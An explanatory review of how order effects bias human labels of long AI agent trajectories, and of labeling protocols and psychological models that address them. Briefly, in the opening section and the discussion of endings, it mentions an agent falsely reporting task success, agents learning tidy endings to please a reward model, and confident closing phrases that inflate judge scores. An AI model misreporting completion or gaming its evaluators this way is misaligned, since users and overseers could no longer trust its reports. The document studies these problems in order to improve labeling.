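# Labeling protocols that counter order effects in human judgments of long agent trajectories

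## How people label long agent episodes, and where order can bias the label

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking through web pages, editing files, running commands or moving a robot's arm. The full record of what it observed and did on one task is its trajectory, or episode. Developers have people judge trajectories to compare agents and to train them. The training often uses a reward model, which learns from the human labels to score behavior in place of a human judge. If the labels contain a systematic error, the reward model can learn it too.

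Labels can be wrong because of order effects, which are changes in judgment caused only by the order in which a labeler sees the material. Long episodes are prone to these effects because nobody can hold a hundred steps in mind at once. A labeling protocol, meaning the rules for what labelers see and what they must answer, can reduce or worsen order effects.

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and command line, and their errors often come to light late. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked an agent running on Kimi-K3 for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3, kept building on that mistake, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had completed the task. In the failures the team annotated, 78.1% of errors came to light three or more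 steps after the step that caused them, with a median of 17 steps. Tasks on a recent benchmark typically take more than 300 tool calls. To label such a run correctly, a person has to connect a late step with an early one while the agent's report of success is freshest in memory.

### What labelers record

The simplest label is a verdict of success or failure. For *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automatic judges of computer-use agents, three annotators independently read every screenshot, thought and action in a run before giving this verdict. Two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. Successful runs also received two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for how well the actions matched the task's intent and one for how few steps the agent wasted. For failed runs, the annotators tagged the kinds of error that caused the failure.

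A preference is a choice between two episodes. In *CoArena* (2026), users choose blind between two agents' runs of the same computer task. In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), users vote for the left run, the right run or a tie, and also mark single steps as correct or incorrect. Researchers can also derive preferences from scores. One procedure in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) takes people's ratings of single trajectories, counts the higher-rated one in each pair as preferred, and drops ties. An order effect in the ratings would carry over to these preferences.

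Step labels are hard to assign, although they look more objective. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science graduate students searched long failed runs for the step that was the root cause of the failure. When two students labeled the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs, and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback by the stretch of behavior it covers: a single state, a segment (a run of consecutive steps), an episode, or the agent's behavior as a whole. The longer the stretch, the more impressions a labeler has to combine into one answer, and the order of those impressions can bias that answer.

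### How a reward model learns from preferences

The standard method for agents comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of short video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which clip was better. Their preference model, the formula that links rewards to choices, assumes that every step has a reward r, which depends on what the agent observed and did at that step. The total for a segment A with n steps is the plain sum

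R(A) = r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(aₙ)

and the probability that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference between the two sums:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the sums are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 raises it to 73%, and a difference of 3 to 95%. This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the same form as the standard basis for reward models of text, with one score for the whole response instead of a sum over steps. An algorithm fits the reward model by adjusting r until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

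Every step enters the sum with the same weight. Christiano and colleagues noted in a footnote that this models the person as indifferent to when things happen in the segment, and that discounting over time would also have been reasonable. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, so the assumption could do little harm, but it could do much more over a hundred steps.

Suppose two episodes contain the same four steps in different orders, with rewards of −2, 1, 1, 1 in the first and 1, 1, 1, −2 in the second. Both sums are 1, so the formula predicts that labelers will choose each episode half the time. A labeler who counts the last step double gets totals of 2 and −1, and by the same logistic rule would choose the first episode 95% of the time. The formula has no weight for a step's position, so the fitting algorithm can only account for this habit by changing the rewards of particular steps. Final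 steps usually look different from the rest, since agents tend to finish by saving a file or writing a summary. The fitted model may therefore reward tidy endings too highly, and an agent trained against it would learn to produce them.

### Primacy, recency and the peak-end rule

Two common order effects are primacy, where early material counts for more, and recency, where late material does. Both terms come from memory research, where people who study a list tend to recall the last items best, then the first items, and the middle worst. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues studied order effects in how people judge robots in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*. All participants watched the same six videos of a robot arm, and those who saw the failures last remembered the robot as less competent.

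Under the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience by combining its most intense moment with its final moment, and its duration makes little difference.

*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) describes earlier work in which participants read series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly made every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only adds five minutes of discomfort to the shorter series. An unweighted combination of the peak and the end accounted for 94% of the variance in such judgments. The participants were evaluating someone else's record, roughly as a labeler does, but they were judging discomfort, and judgments of competence may work differently.

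### Three orders that are easy to confuse

Labeling projects often report that they randomized the order of presentation, which can mean any of three orders. *Step order* is the order of the steps within one episode. *Pair order* is which of two episodes the labeler sees first, or on the left. *Queue order* is the order in which separate items come up during a labeler's session.

The order in which people see a pair measurably affects their judgments, but the direction varies. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of judgments on text, annotators favored the response shown second by a margin of 5.1%. This might be a recency effect, or stronger models might have written more of the second responses by chance. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants each critiqued two robots in turn and rated the first one higher on average, 3.86 against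 3.35.

Labeling protocols usually counter order bias by shuffling what labelers see. In the human comparisons for *LH-Bench* (2026), for instance, the interface randomly assigned the two agents' outputs to left and right for every vote. If a labeler favors the left side, that bias helps each agent about half the time and so cancels out. The same method works for queue order, the order in which a labeler sees the items. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed their participants 16 film clips in a row and reversed the order of the clips on two of their four videotapes.

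Each clip on those tapes still ran forward, as agent episodes do. The labeler reads both runs from the first step to the last, whichever run is on the left and wherever the pair falls in the queue, so the closing summary is the last part of each run they see. A project can therefore shuffle its pairs and its queue perfectly and still collect labels with a strong recency effect across steps, which is the kind of order effect that matters for long trajectories.

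### When the end deserves extra weight

Labelers are sometimes right to give more weight to the end of an episode. If a user wants a file converted, the converted file has to exist when the agent stops. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) had annotators judge success by two criteria: whether the computer's final state matched the instruction, and whether the agent had left behind harmful changes that someone would have to undo. Unnecessary clicks did not count against the agent. By these criteria, a labeler who passes over an early mistake that the agent later fixed is judging success correctly. The team labeled steps separately, and deliberately included bad steps from successful runs and good steps from failed ones.

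The final state also contains information about what comes next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, so the equal-weight sum is higher for the car that is about to crash. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the clip with the scrape, and their alternative, the regret model, includes the value of the end state.

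Whether it is a mistake to give more weight to the end of an episode thus depends on what the labeler has to judge. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched a robot work and then bet on it. Once the robot had succeeded, the type of earlier failure no longer made a statistically detectable difference to its perceived reliability. Ignoring those differences may be sensible when betting on the next attempt, but it would be a poor way to judge how carefully the robot had worked along the way.

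It also matters which part of the ending a labeler relies on, because the state of the computer is much stronger evidence of success than the agent's own account of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that language models acting as judges gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 points higher to customer-service runs that contained confident phrases of completion, whatever the actual outcome. This result comes from model judges, but human labelers see the same phrases at the end of a long transcript.

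This bias is hard to measure because moving an error from step 3 to step 97 also changes what the agent could do afterwards. A different label therefore doesn't prove an order effect. A clean test keeps the episode fixed and changes only how the labeler sees it.

### Five remedies

Counterbalancing shows the same material in different orders to different labelers, or twice to the same one. To counterbalance step order, an episode's segments are also shown in reverse, starting with the last. If recency leads labelers to overweight the ending in the original order and the opening in the reversed one, averaging their labels gives a more balanced result, though people may find a backward episode hard to follow.

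A project can also divide the episode into segments and have people judge each one as a whole. Each judgment then covers less of the episode, so order can bias it less. But someone has to combine the results, and everyone may miss an error whose consequences appear several segments later, like the one in the Sweetgreen run.

In some protocols, the labeler sees the whole episode and rates it at intervals along the way. A running overall rating covers everything seen so far. The belief-adjustment model, a theory of how people revise an opinion item by item, addresses this kind of judgment. A segment rating covers only the latest segment, and a formula combines the segment ratings afterwards.

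With a checklist, the judge answers fixed questions before making an overall judgment, or instead of making one. Hu and colleagues score each run by the weighted share of yes-or-no criteria it meets, wherever in the episode the evidence lies. The order of the questions may matter too. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the judge is a language model that has to consider loops, side effects and wasted steps before it decides whether the run succeeded.

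Position weights change the preference model without changing the labeler's task. The model multiplies each reward in the sum by a weight for its place in the episode, so R(A) becomes w₁r(a₁) + w₂r(a₂) + … + wₙr(aₙ). If the weights capture the labelers' bias, developers can drop them afterwards and train the agent on the rewards alone. But the weights may also capture emphasis that the ending deserved, and dropping them would discard that too.

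The case for any of these remedies depends on how much of the order effect it removes, how much money and labeler time it takes, and how much information it loses. It also depends on whether anyone has tried the remedy on judgments of agent behavior, because a method that works for film clips may do little for desktop recordings.

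## What models of sequential judgment predict for each remedy

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model in 1992, and researchers have since applied it to mock jurors, auditors and investors. A labeler who reads an agent trajectory from top to bottom also revises an opinion as evidence arrives, so the model may apply to labeling even though it wasn't designed for it. It is precise enough to predict how each remedy should affect the label.

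### The belief-adjustment model

The labeler starts with an opinion between 0 and 1, for instance 0.5 if the agent is as likely as not to have done the task properly. Each new item of evidence then moves the opinion. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, write the rule, in slightly different letters, as

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ + kₙ × (sₙ − Rₙ)

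Here Cₙ₋₁ is the opinion before the nth item, and Cₙ is the opinion after it. sₙ is the item's strength, and Rₙ is the reference point the labeler compares it with. An item above the reference point raises the opinion, and an item below it lowers it. How far the opinion moves depends on the adjustment weight kₙ.

That weight follows a contrast rule. It equals 1 − Cₙ₋₁ for good evidence, which is how far the opinion can still rise, and Cₙ₋₁ for bad evidence, which is how far it can still fall. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that a high opinion therefore falls more than a low one after bad news and rises less after good news.

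In the adding version of the model, the reference point is always 0 and strengths run from −1 to 1. Take a labeler who starts at 0.5 and sees one good step of strength 0.5 and one bad step of strength −0.5:

- Good then bad: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, then 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.
- Bad then good: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

The second labeler ends up 0.25 higher after seeing the same two steps, which is a recency effect. In this model, the gap always equals the product of the two strengths, whatever the starting opinion, so it should grow as the good step gets better and the bad one worse. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed this in experiments and found that recency persisted even after participants were trained in the task.

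The calculation does not include forgetting. Busemeyer and colleagues cite earlier research that found no correlation between people's recall of the evidence and order effects in their sequential judgments. If the same holds for labelers, letting them scroll back through a recording will not be enough to remove the bias.

Order does not matter when all the evidence points the same way. Each good step then removes a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt, and multiplying fractions gives the same result in any order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) lists this among the model's predictions for auditors. Only mixed episodes, in which an agent does some things well and others badly, are at risk of order effects.

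The Sweetgreen run from the previous section shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a labeler whose opinion is at 0.5 notices the error at step 3 and gives it a strength of −0.6, which lowers the opinion to 0.2. The next forty steps look like modest progress, with a strength of 0.05 each, and raise the opinion to 0.90. If the error had come after those forty steps, the opinion would have ended at 0.37.

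### A second version, and how well the model fits

The reference point can also be the labeler's current opinion. In this averaging version, strengths run from 0 to 1, and each item pulls the opinion towards its own value. Hogarth and Einhorn matched the adding version to evaluation tasks and the averaging version to estimation tasks. *Accumulating Evidence Based on Estimation* describes evaluation as reasoning in a true-or-false framework. A verdict of success or failure is closer to evaluation, and a quality score is closer to estimation.

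Hogarth and Einhorn proved that the averaging version always produces recency, while the adding version does so only for mixed evidence. For example, under averaging, a labeler who starts at 0.5 and sees two good steps, worth 0.6 and then 0.9, ends at 0.71. In the opposite order the labeler ends at 0.63, because the step worth 0.6 is now below the labeler's current score and lowers it. Quality scores should therefore be open to order effects even in runs with no outright mistakes.

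Order effects in real judgments run in the predicted direction. Busemeyer and colleagues describe a study in which 315 physicians estimated the chance that a patient had an infection. Among physicians who saw the history and physical examination first, the average estimate rose from 0.67 to 0.78, then fell to 0.51 after the laboratory tests. Among those who saw the laboratory tests first, it fell from 0.67 to 0.44, then rose to 0.59 after the history and physical examination.

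The model is a better guide to the direction of a bias than to its size or the size of a correction. In another experiment that Busemeyer and colleagues report, 291 students read short criminal cases and estimated the probability of guilt before any evidence, after one side's case and after both. All four comparisons showed recency effects, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. The averaging version, fitted to the same data, gave effects between 0.04 and 0.32. The adding version does only slightly better, giving effects between 0.05 and 0.25 with the evidence strengths implied by the students' first adjustments.

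The belief-adjustment model also leaves open what counts as good evidence. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter than five inches on average. A contestant with a known stake in the answer revealed one stick. When that stick only just supported the contestant's side, participants who expected contestants to show their best evidence moved toward the opposite side, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The rest stayed at 50.1. In the model's terms, the suspicious participants had a reference point above 0. A labeler who expects an agent to present its work in the best light might likewise treat a lukewarm closing summary as evidence that the work went badly.

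### What changes with response mode, complexity and length

Hogarth and Einhorn's model distinguishes step-by-step responding, in which people state an opinion after every item (as in a running overall rating), from end-of-sequence responding, in which they state it once at the end (as in a final rating). *Examining the Effects of Presentation Patterns, Orders, and Information Types* (Almilia, Hartono and colleagues, 2013) restates the predictions for mixed evidence in short series (at most 12 items). The last column below follows from the model's account of long series.

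| Response mode | Short series, simple | Short series, complex | Long series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running overall rating | Recency | Recency | Growing pull towards primacy |
| Final rating only | Primacy | Recency | Growing pull towards primacy |

With a few simple items, a person who answers only at the end can take the first item as an anchor and adjust once for everything after it. The adjustment tends to be too small, so the first item keeps too much influence. With complex items, the person cannot hold everything in mind until the end and silently revises the opinion along the way, which produces the same recency as running ratings. Complexity depends on how long the items are and how familiar the task is, so most agent episodes count as complex. For these episodes, the model gives little reason to expect less recency from final ratings than from running ones. The next section covers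 the laboratory experiments on response mode that test this prediction.

Recency effects should weaken as trajectories get longer. *Accumulating Evidence Based on Estimation* quotes Hogarth and Einhorn's view that, as people take in more evidence, "beliefs are expected to become less sensitive to the impact of new information". They reasoned that each new item is smaller relative to everything the person has already processed. Bervoets, Faure and Renou allow for the same pattern in a mathematical model of a cautious learner, whose response to new data can change with the number of observations.

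The direction of the bias depends on how quickly sensitivity falls. In the averaging version without the contrast rule, if the adjustment weight stays at 0.1, each new item shrinks the influence of all earlier ones by a factor of 0.9, which produces recency. If the weight for the nth item is 1/n, the opinion is a plain average and every item counts equally. Only a weight that falls faster than 1/n produces primacy. Because an item's exact share of the evidence so far is 1/n, Hogarth and Einhorn's reason for declining sensitivity explains a weaker recency effect, but primacy requires an additional cause, such as flagging attention.

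Experiments with longer series have mostly found recency anyway. Pinsker (2011) gave people long runs of good and bad news about a company and found recency in every condition. *An Examination of Order Effects on Investors' Judgments in an Emerging Market* (El-Gazzar, Saleh and Ibrahim, 2018) reports that Pinsker's evidence for recency was weak when ten good items followed ten bad ones or the reverse, and strong with twenty of each. It also cites a later study by Daigle, Pinsker and Pitre, in which investors showed primacy early in a long series and recency as it went on. Pinsker suggests that people who actively look for information may not lose attention in the way the model assumes.

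Some studies point to primacy instead. Rey, Le Goff and colleagues (2019) studied decisions that required people to process a lot of information, and the title of their paper, *The primacy order effect in complex decision making*, indicates that they found primacy. El-Gazzar and colleagues also reported primacy, in experimental markets where people traded a fictitious share after two pieces of good news and two of bad. The model predicts recency for a short, step-by-step series like this one. However, they ran only one market of seven traders for each order, and the trades within a market are not independent, so the result is weak evidence.

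Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, found mixed results across the accounting literature and noted that most studies vary one factor at a time and ignore interactions. Agent labeling depends on such an interaction because the episodes are at once long, complex and mixed. Pinsker's longest series had 40 news items, far fewer than the steps in many agent episodes. The theory cannot predict whether a final rating of such an episode gives more weight to its beginning or its end, so a project has to measure the direction of the effect before correcting for it.

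### Running overall ratings

Running overall ratings record the opinion C. If a project keeps only the last rating, the label includes all the distortion that contrast has built up by then. In the two-step example, the label is 0.375 or 0.625, depending on the order. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites work by Schreiner and colleagues in which people gave disproportionate weight to the most recent outcome when they evaluated a sequence.

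Averaging all the running ratings overcorrects, because the first step influences every rating and the last step influences only one. With a constant adjustment weight of 0.1 and a rating after each of 50 steps, the last step would count about a tenth as much as the first.

A project can make better use of the ratings by calculating the strength of each step from them. In the first order of the example, the labeler's opinion moves from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375. Dividing each change by its adjustment weight gives 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 and −0.375 / 0.75 = −0.5, the original strengths of the two steps. The ratings from the opposite order give the same strengths. In principle, a project could therefore remove the order effect if it stored the full series of ratings, but not if it stored only the final one.

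The calculation is fragile in practice because it needs the right adjustment weights, and the students' judgments of guilt did not follow the contrast rule closely. Small weights also magnify rating errors. At an opinion of 0.95, a good step has a weight of 0.05, so a slip of 0.02 on the rating slider changes the inferred strength by 0.4.

People also leave ratings unchanged. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) examines repeated reports of how likely an AI is to be correct. It builds on a two-stage model by Henckel and colleagues, in which people first decide whether to change their stated belief and then by how much. An average adjustment of 0.1 could come from labelers who adjust by 0.1 at every step, or from labelers who ignore four steps out of five and adjust by 0.5 on the other. If the second group skips steps at random, both groups give the same average weight to each position, but a single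 label from the second group depends heavily on which steps the labeler happened to skip.

Giving a rating may itself change later ones. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* reports that when students acted as jurors, their earlier, tentative verdicts affected their final ones. This kind of commitment would counter recency by keeping the opinion near its early value. Theories differ on whether a first rating should affect a second. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac, 2019) compares two accounts of people who watch evidence, rate it, watch more and rate again. In the Markov account, the person always holds a definite opinion and the first rating only reports it, so the second is unaffected. The quantum account uses mathematics from quantum physics but makes no claim about the physics of the brain. It holds that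 rating helps to form the opinion, so the first rating should interfere with the second.

### Segment ratings

With segment ratings, the labeler instead records the strength s of each segment, and a formula combines them. In the example, the labeler would rate one segment 0.5 and the other −0.5, which average to 0 in either order. The labeler could still favor the beginning or end of each segment, but no bias across segments would remain. The later section on dividing sequences covers bias within segments.

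This holds only if the labeler judges each segment independently. Carry-over between segments can break that independence. A mediocre segment may look worse straight after an excellent one, and the individual ratings then bring back the contrast that the formula was supposed to remove. Giving the segments to different people prevents this, but each person then has less context.

The other failure comes from the episode itself, because what happens in one segment can change what another one means. For example, an agent might copy a folder of photographs to a backup drive and later delete the original. The deletion is harmless if the copy worked but loses the photographs if the copy silently failed, and a person who sees only the deletion cannot tell which happened. A person who rates the copying as it happens may give it full marks, then find out several segments later that the backup is empty.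 The average of their ratings would be wrong even without order effects.

Psychologists have found similar interactions in simpler material. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* proposes that one piece of information can boost or discredit the interpretation of another, so their effects do not add up. Busemeyer and colleagues describe a test of this by Miyamoto, Gonzalez and Tu. People judged event A with X to be more likely than event B with X, but A with Y to be less likely than B with Y. A formula that averages fixed scores for the events cannot reproduce both results, and averaging fixed scores for trajectory segments has the same limitation.

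Letting labelers revise earlier segment ratings after they have seen the whole episode would correct the rating of the failed backup. But they would then judge every segment knowing how the episode ended, and the ending could regain the extra influence that separate ratings had removed. To limit this effect, the protocol could allow a revision only when the labeler can name the later step that changed the meaning of the earlier one.

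### Averaging forward and reversed viewings

Counterbalancing step order tries to cancel bias across two groups of labelers, who view the steps in opposite directions, without changing any one labeler's bias. Suppose each label is a weighted sum of the items in the episode, and an item's weight depends only on its place in the viewing order. The third of ten items in one direction is the eighth in the other, so its weight across the two groups is the average of the weights for places 3 and 8.

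The items end up with equal weights only if every such pair of places has the same total weight. Weights that rise in a straight line meet this condition. If they run from 1 to 10, for example, each pair adds up to 11. Weights that rise along a curve can also meet it, but only if the weight at each place in the first half is as far below the average as its partner's is above it. Recency from repeated adjustment does not meet the condition because its weights change steeply near the end and more gently further back. With a constant adjustment weight of 0.1, each item's weight is 0.9 times that of the item after it.

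| Steps in the episode | One viewing: last step's weight relative to the first | Both viewings averaged: weight at either end relative to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 50 | 175 times | 6.6 times |
| 100 | about 34,000 times | 92 times |

For a ten-step trajectory, the remedy works almost perfectly. For fifty steps, it gives the first and last steps equal weight, but each still counts 6.6 times as much as a step in the middle. This is because one group of labelers remembers the ending and the other the opening, and both give little weight to the steps between. A reward model trained on the averaged labels would no longer favor tidy endings over tidy beginnings, but it could still miss what agents do halfway through a task.

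The relative weight of each segment depends heavily on how often labelers revise their opinions. If the project cuts 50 steps into ten segments and labelers revise once per segment, with the same factor of 0.9, the segments at the ends again count 1.1 times as much as those in the middle. If labelers revise at every step, the end segments still count 5.2 times as much.

Rotating the segments fully equalizes their average weights, whatever the shape of the bias. With five segments, the first labeler sees them in the order 1-2-3-4-5, the second sees 2-3-4-5-1, and so on until each segment has appeared in each position once. Rotation takes five labels per episode instead of two, and four of the five labelers see the episode jump from its end back to its beginning.

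All of this arithmetic assumes that people weight positions the same way in both directions, which the belief-adjustment model gives reason to doubt. A short episode may be simple when it runs forward but complex when it runs backward, because the labeler has to reconstruct what led to what. For final ratings, the model predicts primacy when the episode is simple and recency when it is complex. Both groups would then overweight the opening, forward viewers because they saw it first and backward viewers because they saw it last, so the two biases would add up instead of canceling.

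Showing both directions to the same person creates a further problem, because that person starts the second viewing with an opinion from the first. Using a separate group of labelers for each direction avoids this and lets the project compare the two groups' averages to find out whether there was an order effect to correct.

### Checklists and position weights

As with segment ratings, the position of evidence in the episode should not matter if labelers answer each checklist question on its own evidence and a formula adds up the answers. Checklists have an advantage over segments because a single question can span the whole episode. For example, a labeler has to connect two distant steps to answer "Did the agent confirm that the backup contained the files before deleting the originals?"

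If the labeler gives an overall judgment after the checklist, the answers become a new series of evidence with its own order. A list of ten questions is short and probably simpler than the episode, so the model predicts primacy, with the first questions counting too much. According to the quantum theory of Busemeyer and colleagues, each answer also changes the frame of mind in which a person considers the next question. Both problems are reasons to vary the order of the questions, which is much easier than reversing an episode.

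Position weights in the preference model have to describe the labelers' bias accurately, which is difficult under the contrast rule because a step's influence depends on the labeler's opinion when the step arrives, and only indirectly on its position. In the adding version, order has no effect on an episode whose steps are all good, but a large effect on one that mixes good and bad steps. A single set of weights fitted to both kinds of episode would correct too much in the first and too little in the second. Fitted position weights, which a later section covers, can at best capture the average bias over the training episodes, and a different mix of successes and failures could require different weights.

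## Laboratory experiments on rating during the sequence

An interim rating is one that a person gives during a sequence. The belief-adjustment model predicts that people who state an opinion after every item will give too much weight to the last ones, an effect called recency, and experiments with criminal cases and audits have largely confirmed this. In studies of television pictures, however, viewers showed recency when they gave only a final rating, but not when they also rated along the way. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what people rated and which of their ratings the researchers treated as the overall judgment.

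### Picture quality and pain

Digital compression damages some scenes more than others, so quality varies within a test clip, but engineers still need one score for the whole clip. In *Measurement of scene-dependent quality variations in digitally coded television pictures*, Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995) showed viewers clips of 10 and 30 seconds. In the 30-second clips, the same damage typically lowered ratings by about half a point more on a five-point scale if it came in the last ten seconds than if it came in the first ten.

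The team used a method in which viewers see each clip and its undamaged original in random order and rate both. Pinson and Wolf explain in *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies* that scores from this method depend very little on the clips a viewer saw earlier in the session. The method therefore controls for the order within each pair and the order of clips in the session, but the team still found the recency effect within the clip.

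Hands and Avons (2001) report five experiments in *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*. When viewers gave only a final rating, they scored a 30-second clip lower if the worst pictures came at the end than if they came at the beginning. The difference disappeared when viewers evaluated the picture continuously as they watched.

Ariely (1998), in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, found a similar effect for pain. A vise pressed on a finger of each of 40 volunteers for 10, 20 or 40 seconds, with pressure that rose, fell, did both in turn or stayed constant. After each trial, the volunteers rated its overall pain. In one of two blocks of trials, they also moved a cursor along a scale to report the pain from moment to moment. Ariely standardized the final ratings to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Without the cursor, rising pain scored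 58.9 and falling pain 48.3, a gap of 10.6 points. With the cursor, the scores were 55.2 and 51.4, a gap of 3.8 points.

The volunteers seem to have used their moment-by-moment reports as a record when they gave their final ratings. When Ariely predicted those ratings from several features of each trial, the average of the reports had a positive weight in the block with the cursor and a negative weight in the block without it. Continuous reporting did more than remove an order effect, because it also changed ratings of constant pain. Volunteers rated constant pain of medium strength 43.9 with the cursor and 40.7 without it.

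Some distortions remain even with continuous rating. In *Continuous quality assessment of digitally-coded television pictures* (Aldridge, Hands and colleagues, 1998), viewers rated 24-minute programs continuously and then judged them overall. The worst moments disproportionately influenced the overall judgments, and their duration made little difference. A labeler might likewise let one glaring error outweigh a hundred wasted steps. That is reasonable if the error deleted the user's files, but not if it was a typing mistake that the agent corrected at once.

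Rating during the sequence may not eliminate recency for longer material either. In *Time-varying Image Quality*, Hamberg and de Ridder had people rate a three-minute video continuously and also give overall ratings to stretches of 10 to 180 seconds. To predict the overall ratings from the continuous ones, they had to give older material exponentially less weight, which amounts to recency.

### Ability and evidence

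Like labelers, people who judge a performer's skill have to infer something they cannot see directly. Smith, Greenlees and Manley (2009), in *Influence of order effects and mode of judgement on assessments of ability*, asked 240 ultimate frisbee players to judge another player from eight short clips. Half saw the good clips first and the poor ones last, and the rest saw the same clips in the opposite order.

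Smith's (2009) doctoral thesis, *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability*, describes the experiment and gives the size of the primacy effect in each group. The figures below are on a ten-point scale and are adjusted for each person's rating of a second player whose clips were the same for everyone.

| What raters did between clips | Advantage of starting well |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 |
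| Waited 12 seconds | 0.69 |
| Gave one rating of overall ability | 1.13 |
| Gave five ratings, of ability and four other qualities | 0.01 |

Raters needed about 12 seconds for the five ratings, and the group that only waited that long still showed primacy. The rating itself must therefore have made the difference, but a single overall rating after each clip was not enough. It is less clear whether the single rating increased primacy, despite that group's adjusted gap of 1.13. Smith collected that group's data about a year after the rest, and its gap before the adjustment for the second player was 0.56, smaller than the 0.91 in the group that did nothing between clips.

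The near-zero effect of the five ratings may also be an average of opposite biases. In a second experiment with 160 players, the less experienced raters who judged after every clip showed recency: they rated the improving player 0.84 points above the declining one. The more experienced raters rated the declining player 0.56 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. A labeling project could get the same misleading average if its novices give more weight to endings and its experts give more weight to openings.

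In another of Smith's experiments, making raters accountable for their judgments did not remove primacy from final ratings. In a further experiment, giving raters a different task halfway through the clips turned primacy into recency, although the regular 12-second pauses had changed little. A long break in the middle of an episode could therefore introduce its own order effect.

In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a criminal case with four written pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence, and varied which side came first. One group judged the probability of guilt after every piece and showed a clear recency effect, giving more weight to the later evidence. Its average final rating was 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did, and its verdicts shifted in the same direction. The other group judged only after each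 set of four, and the order made no detectable difference.

In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole. Their average was 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, a difference that was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency arises when people process the latest evidence piece by piece. The result supports this only weakly, because the difference was still in the direction of recency and the reported statistics are compatible with a true gap of about 15 percentage points. A sharper test would add a group that judges the first set as a whole and the last set piece by piece.

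The participants also estimated how likely each piece or set of evidence was if the defendant was guilty and if not. Qiao and Lagnado used these estimates to calculate what each new rating should have been under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. The ratings after single pieces came close to the calculated values. Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order as long as each piece keeps the same strength. The recency effect must therefore have come from small departures from the rule that added up, or from people judging the same piece to be stronger or weaker depending on when they saw it. If the judged strength changes with order, segment ratings are open to the carry-over described in the previous section.

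Professional experience does not reliably prevent order effects. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* reports four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. Order made no difference in the two experiments in which all the evidence pointed the same way. When the evidence was mixed, auditors who responded step by step showed recency in both experiments, and those who responded only at the end showed it in only one. Rating only at the end therefore avoids recency in some cases but not others, and Qiao and Lagnado cite further legal studies that found recency in final judgments.

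Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, compared rating after every item with rating once at the end, using the same participants for both. Eighty children, aged about six or nine, saw four cards one at a time. In one version of the task, each card showed whether a child in a story had been nice or naughty in a given month, and the participants judged how nice the child had been all year. They showed strong recency when they updated their judgment after every card and none when they judged once at the end. If they had simply forgotten the early cards, both kinds of judgment should have shown recency. The extra weight of the newest card was short-lived, and the participants also developed a more stable opinion that reflected all the cards.

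### Why the results disagree

In the studies of television and pain, people reported the current quality or pain, then gave a separate final rating. These momentary reports are similar to segment ratings. In the studies of ability and evidence, people gave running overall ratings, and the researchers took the last one as the verdict.

| Study | Rated along the way | Taken as the verdict | Material | Effect of rating along the way |
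|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and Avons | Picture quality, continuously | Separate final rating | Perceptual | Recency disappeared |
| Ariely | Pain at the moment | Separate final rating | Perceptual | Gap between rising and falling pain shrank by nearly two-thirds |
| Smith, five ratings per clip | Player's qualities so far | Last ratings | Video of skill | Primacy disappeared |
| Qiao and Lagnado | Guilt so far | Last rating | Written evidence | Recency appeared |
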